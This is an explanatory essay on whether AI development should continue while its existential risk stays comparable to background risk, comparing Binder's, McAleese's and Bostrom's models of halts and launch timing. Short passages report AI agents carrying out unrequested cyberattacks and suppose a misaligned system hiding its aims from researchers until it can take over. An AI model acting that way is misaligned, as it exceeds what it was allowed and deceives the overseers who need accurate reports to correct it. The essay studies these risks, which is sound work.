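# Should AI development continue until its danger matches other existential risks?

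## The rule and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nuclear war, pandemics and large asteroid impacts all pose existential risks. Many researchers expect a greater risk from AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, because people might lose control of them or use them to build weapons. Proposed responses range from an indefinite worldwide ban to no restraint at all. Under one intuitively appealing rule between these extremes, AI development should continue while the danger it adds is comparable to the existential risks humanity already faces, and should stop once the danger is clearly larger.

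The argument for the rule starts from the fact that stopping AI would still leave humanity exposed to nuclear arsenals, natural disasters and whatever biological tools arrive next. AI could also bring large benefits, including cures for diseases and perhaps much longer lives. A sufficiently able system that did what its makers intended might even offset some of the danger it adds by helping to prevent wars or counter new pathogens. If AI adds no more danger than people already live with, avoiding that danger does not seem worth giving up these benefits.

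In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to bypass surgery for severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that keeps adding up. Bostrom thinks this analogy is better than the one some critics draw with Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by declining to play.

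The rule is best understood as a family of arguments from several authors, which share a comparison but differ over what goes into it. Bostrom lists predecessors mostly in economics and philosophy. Jones (2024), for instance, worked out how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, while Binder (2021) compared accumulated background danger with the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. McAleese (2022) came closest to the plain rule in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluding that delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

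People oppose the rule for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban because they regard catastrophe as almost certain. Someone could share their estimate and still accept the rule, since every version of it would recommend stopping at that level of risk. Others reject weighing the danger against the benefits, and hold that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. Still others object that nobody knows the danger well enough to compare it with anything.

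### Risk over time

Background risk is the existential risk per year from everything except advanced AI. If AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic, the extra danger would count as AI risk.

Comparing AI's danger with other existential risks requires a common unit. This is usually the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the standard formula, in which the probability of surviving for a time t under a constant hazard δ is e^(−δt). For monthly figures, a discrete version is easier to use. If the chance of catastrophe in any month is h, the chance over a year is 1 − (1 − h)^12, so a hazard of 1% a month comes to about 11.4% a year. This is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can first happen in a later month only if the earlier months pass without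 one. Similarly, 0.1% a year accumulates to about 9.5% over a century.

The formula implies that catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard never falls towards zero. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving drops to one half after roughly 690 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-term survival is possible only if the world is on track to keep getting safer. This is why a permanent halt can look like a bad choice even to someone who cares only about survival.

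Not all danger works this way. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and transition risk to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), with some scattered earlier mentions. A state risk grows the longer one stays in a situation. For example, without any defence against asteroids, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, however long the move takes. Bostrom called this "step risk", but the common name is now the one Toby Ord used in *The Precipice* (2020).

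A state risk gives people a reason to leave the dangerous state soon. A transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay, so whether to delay depends on whether people can use the extra time to make the transition safer.

The launch of the first superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. According to McAleese, the danger rises sharply at the launch and then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence prevents all later ones. The second possibility is a strong assumption, because part of AI's danger would also accumulate over time if several developers launched powerful systems one after another, or if criminals could misuse the systems for as long as they stayed in service.

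### Three readings

Discussions of the rule often run together three different tests. None has a settled name, so the labels here are only descriptive.

- The level rule: continue development while the danger AI adds per year is no greater than the background risk per year, so that with a background risk of 0.1% a year, AI may add up to 0.1%.
- The waiting rule: delay while a further year lowers AI's transition risk by more than that year's background risk costs, so that it is worth waiting a year to cut the launch risk from 5% to 4.5% if the year costs 0.1%, and right to proceed once the gain has shrunk to 0.1 of a percentage point.
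- The risk ceiling: hold each developer to a fixed limit on the danger it may cause, whatever the background risk, such as 1% a month.

These rules are easy to confuse. McAleese's headline conclusion sounds like the level rule because it compares the size of AI risk with that of the other risks, but his calculation uses a version of the waiting rule. He estimates how much a year of safety research would lower AI risk, and favours delay as long as the other risks add less than that during the year.

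A made-up case shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year, launching a superintelligence now carries a one-off risk of 5%, and another year of safety work would reduce that only to 4.95%. Development must halt under the level rule, because a launch this year would add fifty times the background risk. It should proceed under the waiting rule, because a year's delay would reduce the launch risk by 0.05 percentage points but add 0.1 points of background risk. A ceiling of 1% a month would rule out a launch if the whole 5% risk fell in one month, but would allow it if the same risk were spread evenly over six.

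For a one-off launch, the level rule is always at least as strict as the waiting rule. If the launch risk is smaller than one year's background risk, waiting cannot reduce it by more than one year's background risk, so whenever the level rule permits a launch, the waiting rule does too. But the waiting rule can permit a launch that the level rule forbids, as the 5% case shows.

Another difficulty with the level rule is that it requires a yearly rate, which a transition risk does not naturally have. A 5% launch risk spread over fifty years becomes about 0.1% a year, which passes the test even though the total danger is the same. The rule therefore suits dangers that accumulate, such as misuse of deployed systems, better than it suits the launch of something new.

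The figure of 1% a month comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under its most ambitious option, independent assessors would estimate each company's danger in advance, and the government would require, for example, "less than 1% existential risk per month". The figure is based on illustrative guesses. The paper assumes eighteen months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outclasses top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. Regulation might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

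Three companies exactly at this ceiling would together run a risk of about 30% in a year. Its proposers call the ceiling enormously high and contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They based it on what they think one country could achieve alone. It does not depend on background risk, so a risk ceiling may be far above or far below the limit set by the level rule.

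### What a halt would stop

In this debate, a halt means an enforced stop, temporary or indefinite, to building more capable AI systems. Existing systems could keep running. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would have to use all their computing capacity to run existing models for outside customers. They could no longer train more capable models, even for their own use, but the chatbots and coding tools that people already rely on would stay available.

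Some progress would continue during such a halt. Companies might stockpile training data for use afterwards, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run old models more cheaply. Safety research poses a harder problem, because much of it needs computing power and a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. The same group also describes a milder scheme that would slow development rather than halt it. Companies would reserve 70% of computing capacity for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they must publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities.

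The comparison should include only the dangers and benefits of new AI systems. A halt can't remove the danger from systems already in service, which would continue. It would give up only the benefits that new systems would have brought, including any protection against other risks.

### The quantities, and where they come from

Anyone applying the rule needs figures for up to four things.

| Quantity | Where it is needed | What it rests on |
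|---|---|---|
| Background risk | Level rule, waiting rule | Long-run records for natural disasters; judgement for human-made dangers |
| AI risk | All three readings | Judgement |
| Safety progress rate | Waiting rule | Judgement |
| Value of AI's benefits | Any version that counts more than survival | Records of present deaths and illness; judgement about what AI would change |

The estimate for natural risk is the best founded. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a figure of less than one in 870,000 per year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) drew from records of past natural catastrophes and from how long other mammal species typically last. No estimate for human-made dangers has a similar basis, because no existential catastrophe has occurred yet.

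Most of the background risk seems to be human-made, so it matters a good deal which human-made risks one counts. McAleese, borrowing most of his figures from Ord, puts natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year in total. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or about 0.08% a year. Including them makes the benchmark for AI risk more than twenty times higher.

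There is even less evidence for estimating AI risk and the safety progress rate (the fraction by which a year of further work lowers the probability that advanced AI causes catastrophe). McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would reduce this by about one percentage point, or a fiftieth of the starting risk. He acknowledges the uncertainty but argues that an estimate within one order of magnitude is good enough, because the various risks differ by several orders of magnitude.

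That seems right for the comparison with asteroids and volcanoes, where the gap is enormous, but it is less reassuring for the comparison with other new technologies. If research reduced AI risk by 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 1, an error McAleese would regard as acceptable, the gain from waiting would be close to the 0.08% annual risk from those technologies.

The rule accounts for AI's benefits through expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. In Bostrom's example, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises expected lifespan as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any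 x below about 97%. If success would raise the average to only 60 years, the cut-off drops to one third.

Young adults' death rates are recorded, but the idea that superintelligence could give everyone the same rates is conjecture. Bostrom's result depends heavily on that conjecture and on whose lives are counted. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. An impersonal view also counts the value of possible future generations, which makes extinction a vastly greater loss than the remaining years of those now alive. On either view, once the calculation includes benefits, the acceptable danger need not be close to the background risk.

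### Why the question is live in late 2026

Developers, researchers and litigants are now asking for some kind of restraint. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools that deliberate pacing would require. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Yet in *We Must Pace the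 Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", while promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Four nonprofits want to go further, and on November 12 they asked a California court to bar five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes another lawsuit against some of the same companies, in which AI users in Florida and California allege that the developers illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

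## Models of when waiting stops lowering total risk

Binder's 2021 model, which is about the simplest possible treatment of the trade-off, turns the waiting rule into a formula for exactly how much launch risk is worth taking. It counts only survival, leaving out the longer and better lives that Bostrom (2026) includes.

### Binder's model

Binder assumes that people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose. In the model, humanity is permanently safe if the superintelligence shares people's aims, and goes extinct if it doesn't. The model treats all good outcomes as equally good and leaves out outcomes that might be worse than extinction.

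Call the background risk b, and let p(t) be the probability that a system launched at time t turns out well. Humanity has to survive until t, which has probability e^(−bt), and then the launch has to succeed. The overall chance of a good outcome is therefore

W(t) = e^(−bt) × p(t).

To find the best date, differentiate with respect to t:

W′(t) = e^(−bt) × [p′(t) − b × p(t)].

The part outside the brackets is always positive, so waiting raises the chance of survival as long as p′(t)/p(t) is greater than b. This ratio is the relative gain in launch safety from waiting a little longer. The best launch date is when the ratio has fallen to b, the background risk.

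The expected loss from waiting depends on p(t) because a catastrophe during the delay loses something only if the launch would have gone well. If a launch has even odds of success, a year of background risk at 0.1% lowers the overall chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points.

Getting a number out of the model requires some assumption about safety research. Binder takes b as constant and supposes that AI risk, r = 1 − p, falls exponentially at a rate g, so that r(t) = r(0) × e^(−gt). Here g is the safety progress rate. Launch safety then improves at a rate of g × r, and the condition for the best date becomes g × r = b × (1 − r), or

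r = b / (b + g).

This is the highest launch risk worth taking. Above it people should wait, and at or below it they should launch.

Binder's example uses a background risk of 0.1% a year and a safety progress rate of 10% a year. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or just under 1%. If a launch today would carry a risk of 10%, that risk would take about 23 years to fall to the threshold, and the background risk over those years would total about 2.3%. Waiting until then gives a total chance of survival of 0.977 × 0.990, or nearly 97%, compared with 90% for launching at once.

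With these inputs, a halt of more than two decades is worthwhile, but not one that lasts until the launch is almost perfectly safe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The model also implies a limit on how long a halt can be worthwhile, because humanity could die out from other causes while it waits. If launching now gives a 90% chance of survival and background risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the wait falls to 90% after 105 years, so no improvement in safety could justify a longer delay. If launching now gives a 50% chance of survival, the limit is about 690 years.

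### What happens when the inputs change

All these figures are illustrative, so how the answer changes with them is more informative than any single result. The table keeps the starting risk at 10%, so launching immediately gives a 90% chance of survival in every row.

| Background risk per year | Safety progress rate per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
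| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 46 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 11 years | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% | 38 years | 93.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 years | 90.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 16.7% | none | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |

Raising the background risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, lifts the threshold from 1% to about 9%. A year's wait is then optimal, but it raises the chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points. Cutting the safety progress rate tenfold has the same effect on the threshold and on survival, because both depend only on the ratio of g to b, but the optimal wait is ten times longer.

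Launching at once becomes better than waiting when safety progress is slow enough. With a background risk of 0.1%, this happens if AI risk falls by less than about 0.9% of its current level each year. For example, a launch risk of 10% would have to take more than a year to fall to 9.91%.

This break-even rate is b × (1 − r)/r, where r is the starting risk, so it falls sharply as that risk rises. If a launch now carries a 50% risk, safety has to improve by only 0.1% a year for waiting to be worthwhile. At a starting risk of 1%, the required rate is nearly 10% a year. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore need much less confidence in safety research to favour a delay. They still need some, because if safety doesn't improve at all, launching is the better choice in the model at any level of danger.

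McAleese makes the same comparison one year at a time. If the only other dangers were natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, a year's delay would reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it increased the other risks. In that case, he thinks humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. Including other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, lowers the ratio to about twelve.

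McAleese's assumption about safety research differs from Binder's. He expects the easiest discoveries to come first, which would slow progress, but he also expects more researchers to join the field and their experiments to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence becomes clearer. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so in his model the risk falls from 50% by a constant one percentage point a year.

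The shape of this curve makes a large difference. If AI risk falls steadily and background risk is 0.08% a year, each year of waiting removes more risk than it adds until AI risk reaches zero after 50 years, and the chance of survival is about 96%. If AI risk starts falling at the same speed but declines exponentially, by 2% a year, the best wait is about 128 years and the chance of survival is only 87%. McAleese concedes that with diminishing returns, another year of waiting would at some point reduce AI risk by less than the danger it adds from other technologies.

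*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rougher version of the test. Its example assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk of 10% if people built superintelligence now. A ten-year delay would then make sense only if it brought the AI risk below 9%. Binder's formula puts the break-even point at 9.1%, because the background risk matters only in the 90% of cases where an immediate launch would have gone well. The example is useful mainly because people can try to answer whether ten more years of work would remove a tenth of the danger, whereas a yearly rate is hard to have intuitions about.

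Some forecasts suggest they would remove far more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on humanity. He put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the United States and China agreed to spend roughly a decade developing AI slowly and openly. If "more likely than not" is taken as 50%, these estimates imply a safety progress rate of about 12% a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put takeover risk at 75% with almost no dedicated effort and 7% with ten years of extensive, internationally coordinated safety work, which implies a rate of about 24% a year.

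These rates are probably too high to use for a halt alone. Both comparisons change effort and political will as well as time, so a halt during which few people worked on safety would not achieve these rates. The estimates are also personal judgements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of the pace of AI development, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

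This matters less if the starting risk is high. If that risk is 50%, launching immediately would be the better choice only if Kokotajlo's rate were at least a hundred times too optimistic.

### Where the level rule and the waiting rule disagree

Binder's threshold is a version of the waiting rule. In the original example, it allows a launch when the risk is about 1%, whereas the level rule requires waiting 46 years for the risk to fall to 0.1%. The total chance of survival under the level rule is 95.4%, which is 1.3 percentage points lower than with a launch at the best date.

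The gap comes from the period over which background risk is counted. When b is much smaller than g, the threshold b/(b + g) is close to b/g, the background risk that builds up over 1/g years. At a safety progress rate of 10%, that period is ten years. The waiting rule thus also compares AI's danger with humanity's other dangers, but over the time research takes to remove about 63% of AI risk. Someone who thinks the two dangers should be comparable could keep that idea by using this period instead of a single year.

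The disagreement is greatest when safety research has stalled. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk, a hundred times the yearly background risk, and further work won't lower it. The level rule requires an indefinite halt. But waiting ten years would cut the chance of survival from 90% to 89.1%, and each further decade would cut it again. A halt makes sense here only if people expect research to start making progress, or if they doubt that a successful launch would remove the background risk.

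The level rule can also permit development that the waiting rule would stop. This can happen in the years before a one-off launch, but not in the launch year itself. Suppose AI currently adds a 0.05% risk each year through misuse, half the background risk, and development is five years from a launch that carries a 10% risk. Suppose also that a ten-year halt now would halve the launch risk. Continuing gives a survival chance of about 89.3%, while halting first gives about 93.4%, even after ten more years of background risk. The level rule would still permit development in each of the first four years, because AI's risk in those years is below the background risk.

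A defender of the level rule could reply that it would still forbid the launch, and that people could do the ten years of safety work then, which would be just as good in this example. This works only if developers recognise the dangerous system before they build it and can still stop. If either condition fails, waiting for the yearly danger to rise would be too late.

The waiting rule, p′/p = b, accounts only for the immediate gain from waiting, so it can miss a larger gain later, as Binder mentions in a footnote. If safety research will make no progress for ten years and then cut the launch risk from 10% to 2%, comparing launching now with waiting one more year favors launching immediately, even though waiting the full decade would give a 97% chance of survival. A sensible version of the rule has to compare launching now with launching at every later date, which requires a forecast of safety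 research many years ahead.

### If one success does not end the danger

Binder's result depends on a single launch determining the outcome. If three developers instead launch separate systems on the same day, with equal and independent risks, and all three must go well, the acceptable risk per launch falls to about 0.33%. This is because the total acceptable risk is still about 1%, now divided among three launches.

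Launches spread over time are harder to model because the effect of a delay depends on how danger varies with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly hazard is proportional to the pace of technological progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on any stretch of development, so the total danger changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, and the pace doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total danger. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the pace lowers the total by about 30%.

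A permanent stop is always safest in this model of transition risk, since people never carry out the later, dangerous experiments. But a temporary halt that only delays the same experiments, without improving safety, leaves their total danger unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that good policy widens the range of conditions in which faster progress is safer, because greater danger at any one time leads to more spending on protection. They do not claim that this holds for every plausible model.

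The results depend even more on the assumption that success eliminates background risk. Suppose a successful launch only lowers that risk from b to c. Over any fixed future period, each year of waiting then adds a risk of b − c, because people would have faced the remaining risk anyway. If superintelligence removes only half of a 0.1% background risk, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.5% and the best wait grows from 23 to 30 years. If it removes none, there is no survival reason to launch while safety is still improving.

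Launching advanced AI could even make other dangers worse. Replying to Denkenberger, Michael Dickens guessed that widely available AI tools would raise other risks, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. He guessed that a superintelligence with something like the powers of a world government would lower those risks if it didn't kill everyone. On this view, Binder's model fits only the second kind of system, because a launch that left many competing systems under different people's control would not provide the protection that justifies its risk.

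Background risk might also decline without superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as societies grow richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the risk can rise at first and later fall. If it falls fast enough, humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely without launching superintelligence, and it no longer follows that people should eventually launch it no matter how dangerous it is.

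Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a hazard of 0.1% a year today and a 65% chance of long-term survival. Moving all technology forward by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, which gives some sense of how much a delay might lower it. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero, because stopping growth is not safe when dangerous technologies already exist.

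The result concerns an equal acceleration of everything that affects risk, including vaccines, monitoring and other protections, so it is not an argument against halting AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their own fixed schedule. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive value to zero. Halting AI while medicine and AI safety research continue resembles the reverse of this case.

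### If the two risks affect each other

In the basic model, background risk stays the same whatever happens in AI. Several authors doubt this. Denkenberger expects the danger of nuclear war and pandemics to rise during the approach to superintelligence and then largely disappear. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives similar reasons. Early systems might make engineered pandemics more likely before better ones can prevent them, and rival powers might be more inclined to fight while the outcome is still open.

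A halt avoids the extra danger only if it comes before such capabilities exist, because existing systems stay in service after a halt. If AI had already raised the background risk to 0.5% a year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, the threshold at a safety progress rate of 10% would be nearly 5%. The best wait from a 10% starting risk would then shrink to about seven years.

McAleese points out, however, that a war between great powers could make AI more dangerous by wrecking cooperation and encouraging reckless development. A longer delay leaves more time for such a war, and even if the war didn't kill everyone, the eventual launch might be riskier than the one postponed. McAleese also suggests slowing other dangerous technologies alongside AI, which would make waiting less risky. Halving the background risk during the wait would raise the best achievable survival chance in Binder's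 example from about 97% to 98%.

### If a halt slows safety research

The model assumes that safety progress comes with time. But a halt could reduce that progress, since researchers learn a good deal by studying advanced systems and may come to rely on them for help. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human and thinking a hundred times faster.

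The best time to halt could depend heavily on how fast safety research progresses during the halt. As a made-up example, suppose a halt today yields safety progress of only 1% a year, while three more years of development would produce AI assistants that raise it to 20%. In both cases, launch risk is 10% when the halt begins and background risk is 0.1% a year. Halting today gives a survival chance of about 90%. Halting in three years gives almost 98%, minus whatever danger the extra development adds, so the later halt is better if that danger is below about 8 percentage points.

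That allowance is generous, but not absurdly large for people who share Kokotajlo's fears. The assistants must also be trustworthy. Kokotajlo warns that a capable system with the wrong aims might realise this about itself and hide it until it no longer needed to. Researchers relying on such a system could believe that the launch was getting safer when it wasn't, and if they followed the waiting rule, they would then proceed on false figures.

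Forethought expects takeover risk to be lower if superintelligence arrives later, partly because more people and money will have gone into preventing it. Progress may also be slower by then, which would give weaker, trusted systems more time to help control stronger ones. The main counterargument is that today's methods might be unusually safe, because current models pick up a detailed understanding of human values from human writing. If engineers spent a long halt finding a very different route to superintelligence, they could lose this advantage, and AI risk would rise with time.

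A halt might also break down. Kokotajlo notes that the world's computing capacity keeps growing, so developers who resumed racing after some years could have ten or even a hundred times as much and would move correspondingly faster. His group's plan would deal with this by destroying the data centres built since the agreement. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware lets more organisations attempt a launch, including some that can't afford a safety team.

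In Binder's example, a completed 23-year halt gives a survival chance of 96.7%. Suppose that if the halt collapsed, the launch that followed would be twice as dangerous as one today, with a survival chance of 80%. The halt is then better than launching at once only if the probability of collapse is below about 40%. A fairly unreliable agreement could meet this condition, but the threshold would be much lower if safety research were slow.

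### Actors who look to their own survival

So far b has stood for the danger to humanity as a whole. Binder observes that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals and descendants, which is always less secure than humanity's. For example, a government can lose a nuclear war that humanity survives. If a government estimates its own risk of destruction at 1% a year and expects superintelligence to protect it, its threshold is about 9% rather than 1%.

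If the launch risk started at 10%, such a government would wait less than a year, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 91%, six percentage points lower than it could have been. The government would launch this early even with its facts right, because it counts a danger that is large for itself and small for everyone else.

Binder concludes from this that publishing safety research may increase existential risk. A technique that reduces launch risk from 12% to 8% could bring it below a selfish actor's threshold while leaving it far above humanity's, and the actor would launch at once. But this conclusion requires an assumption beyond the model, because without the technique the same actor would have waited about three years and launched at a higher risk of 9%. Publishing the technique does harm only if somebody would have used those three years to restrain the actor, or if a more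 careful developer would have launched first.

Competition could make matters even worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between rivals in which everyone suffers the catastrophe regardless of who causes it. The danger reduces each rival's payoff equally whether it launches first or second, so it cancels out of the decision about when to launch and, in this model, does not deter anyone from racing, however large the catastrophe.

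Other assumptions give a less bleak result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between racing and safety, and that can regard catastrophe as worse than losing the race. It uses an illustrative catastrophe risk of 15%. In this model, a leading country that fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway chooses to pause. If the country behind it also fears catastrophe enough, both put safety first out of self-interest.

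## How the benefits of AI change the acceptable risk

The models in the previous section measure only humanity's survival, so a year's delay does no more harm than a year of background risk. The harm to people alive today may be much greater. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, which is several times the background risk in most of the examples so far. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, people who cared mainly about those now living could reasonably accept a far more dangerous launch.

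Published estimates of the acceptable risk from AI range from under 0.3% to 97%. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether AI would lengthen lives or only increase wealth, and about how quickly additional wealth would stop mattering.

### Longer lives

The 97% limit comes from Bostrom's comparison of 1,400 remaining years of life with 40. The general version of the calculation allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now gives existing people a better prospect than never launching as long as

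x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If the annual death rate is constant, average remaining life in years is one divided by that rate, so an average of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year, and 1,400 years means about 0.07%. Improving the quality of life raises the maximum acceptable risk most when AI extends life only a little. If AI raised the average only to 60 years, making each year twice as good would raise that maximum from 33% to 67%.

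The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching today only with never launching, not with launching later at a lower risk. A patient facing certain death might accept an operation that kills 95 patients in 100, but not if a better surgeon were available next month. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Averaging lifespans also treats a risk shared by everyone the same as the certain death of some people. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of humanity killed at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people satisfies the same inequality if the other 4% go on to live 1,400 years, since the average is then 56 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would endorse that trade. People who reject it but accept the gamble need a reason to treat a shared risk differently from a certain sacrifice. Such reasons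 exist, such as everyone facing the same odds in the gamble, but the expected-lifespan calculation doesn't include them.

### Adding the option of waiting

Bostrom's next model lets people postpone the launch while safety improves. In the previous section's notation, r is the risk of a launch and g is the safety progress rate. Expected remaining life is then highest if the launch happens when

r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g).

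This is almost Binder's formula, but with the ordinary death rate in place of background risk. The table compares the two formulas, using a background risk of 0.1% a year for the one that counts only survival.

| Safety progress rate per year | Launch threshold, survival only | Launch threshold, lifespan of existing people | Best wait on the lifespan view, from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 69% | none |
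| 3% | 3.2% | 44% | 4 years |
| 10% | 1.0% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 5 years |

If the risk starts at 10% and safety improves by 10% a year, someone who counted only survival would wait 23 years, while someone maximising the lifespan of existing people would launch at once. But the 97% limit on acceptable risk applies only if safety never improves, so even the second person would not accept a risk close to that here.

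In the last column, as throughout Bostrom's results, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished, and when it is slow, people die during a delay that reduces the risk very little. Long delays make sense only when progress falls between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

These waits are probably too short because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5%. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the coming year, more than three times the actual toll. The world's population is fairly young, so most people alive today will die decades from now. At the present death rate of 0.75%, and with safety improving by 10% a year, the threshold is about 6% instead of 19%. The threshold would rise as today's population aged, but someone starting from a 20% risk would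 still wait for years, compared with less than four months in Bostrom's version.

Under the same formula, the answer varies greatly between individuals. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for now they lose nothing by waiting and should wait as long as safety is improving at all. Someone with a 6% chance of dying this year should accept a launch risk of up to 37%. Bostrom therefore expects old, sick and poor people to benefit from an earlier launch, and argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward. Many old people presumably also care about their grandchildren's interests, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out because the young care about their parents and grandparents too.

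### Discounting and diminishing returns

A life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years only if every year counts equally, however far off it is. Bostrom tests two alternatives to this assumption.

One is a discount rate, which makes each later year count for a little less. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years have a present value of about 33 years, and 40 expected years have a present value of about 18. The highest acceptable risk for a choice between now and never then drops from 97% to 44%. Even an infinite lifespan would raise it only to 45%, so the very high acceptable risk in the first calculation comes mostly from centuries that many people would barely consider when making a decision.

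The other is diminishing returns, which means an extra decade is worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. The model represents this with a curvature parameter of 0.26, a typical value in health economics research, where zero would mean no diminishing returns. This curvature is quite mild. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39% chance of immediate death for a 61% chance of doubling their remaining years.

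| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year counts equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, diminishing returns of 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 60 years, every year counts equally | 33% |
| 60 years, 3% discount rate | 15% |

Discounting has much less effect on when to launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold only from 19% to 16%, because it shrinks both the gain from making the future safer and the loss from delaying it.

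If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 26%. Further improvements in quality soon make little difference. However good that life is, the threshold with these inputs never exceeds about 35%, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Once that life is good enough, the effect of discounting reverses and favors an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

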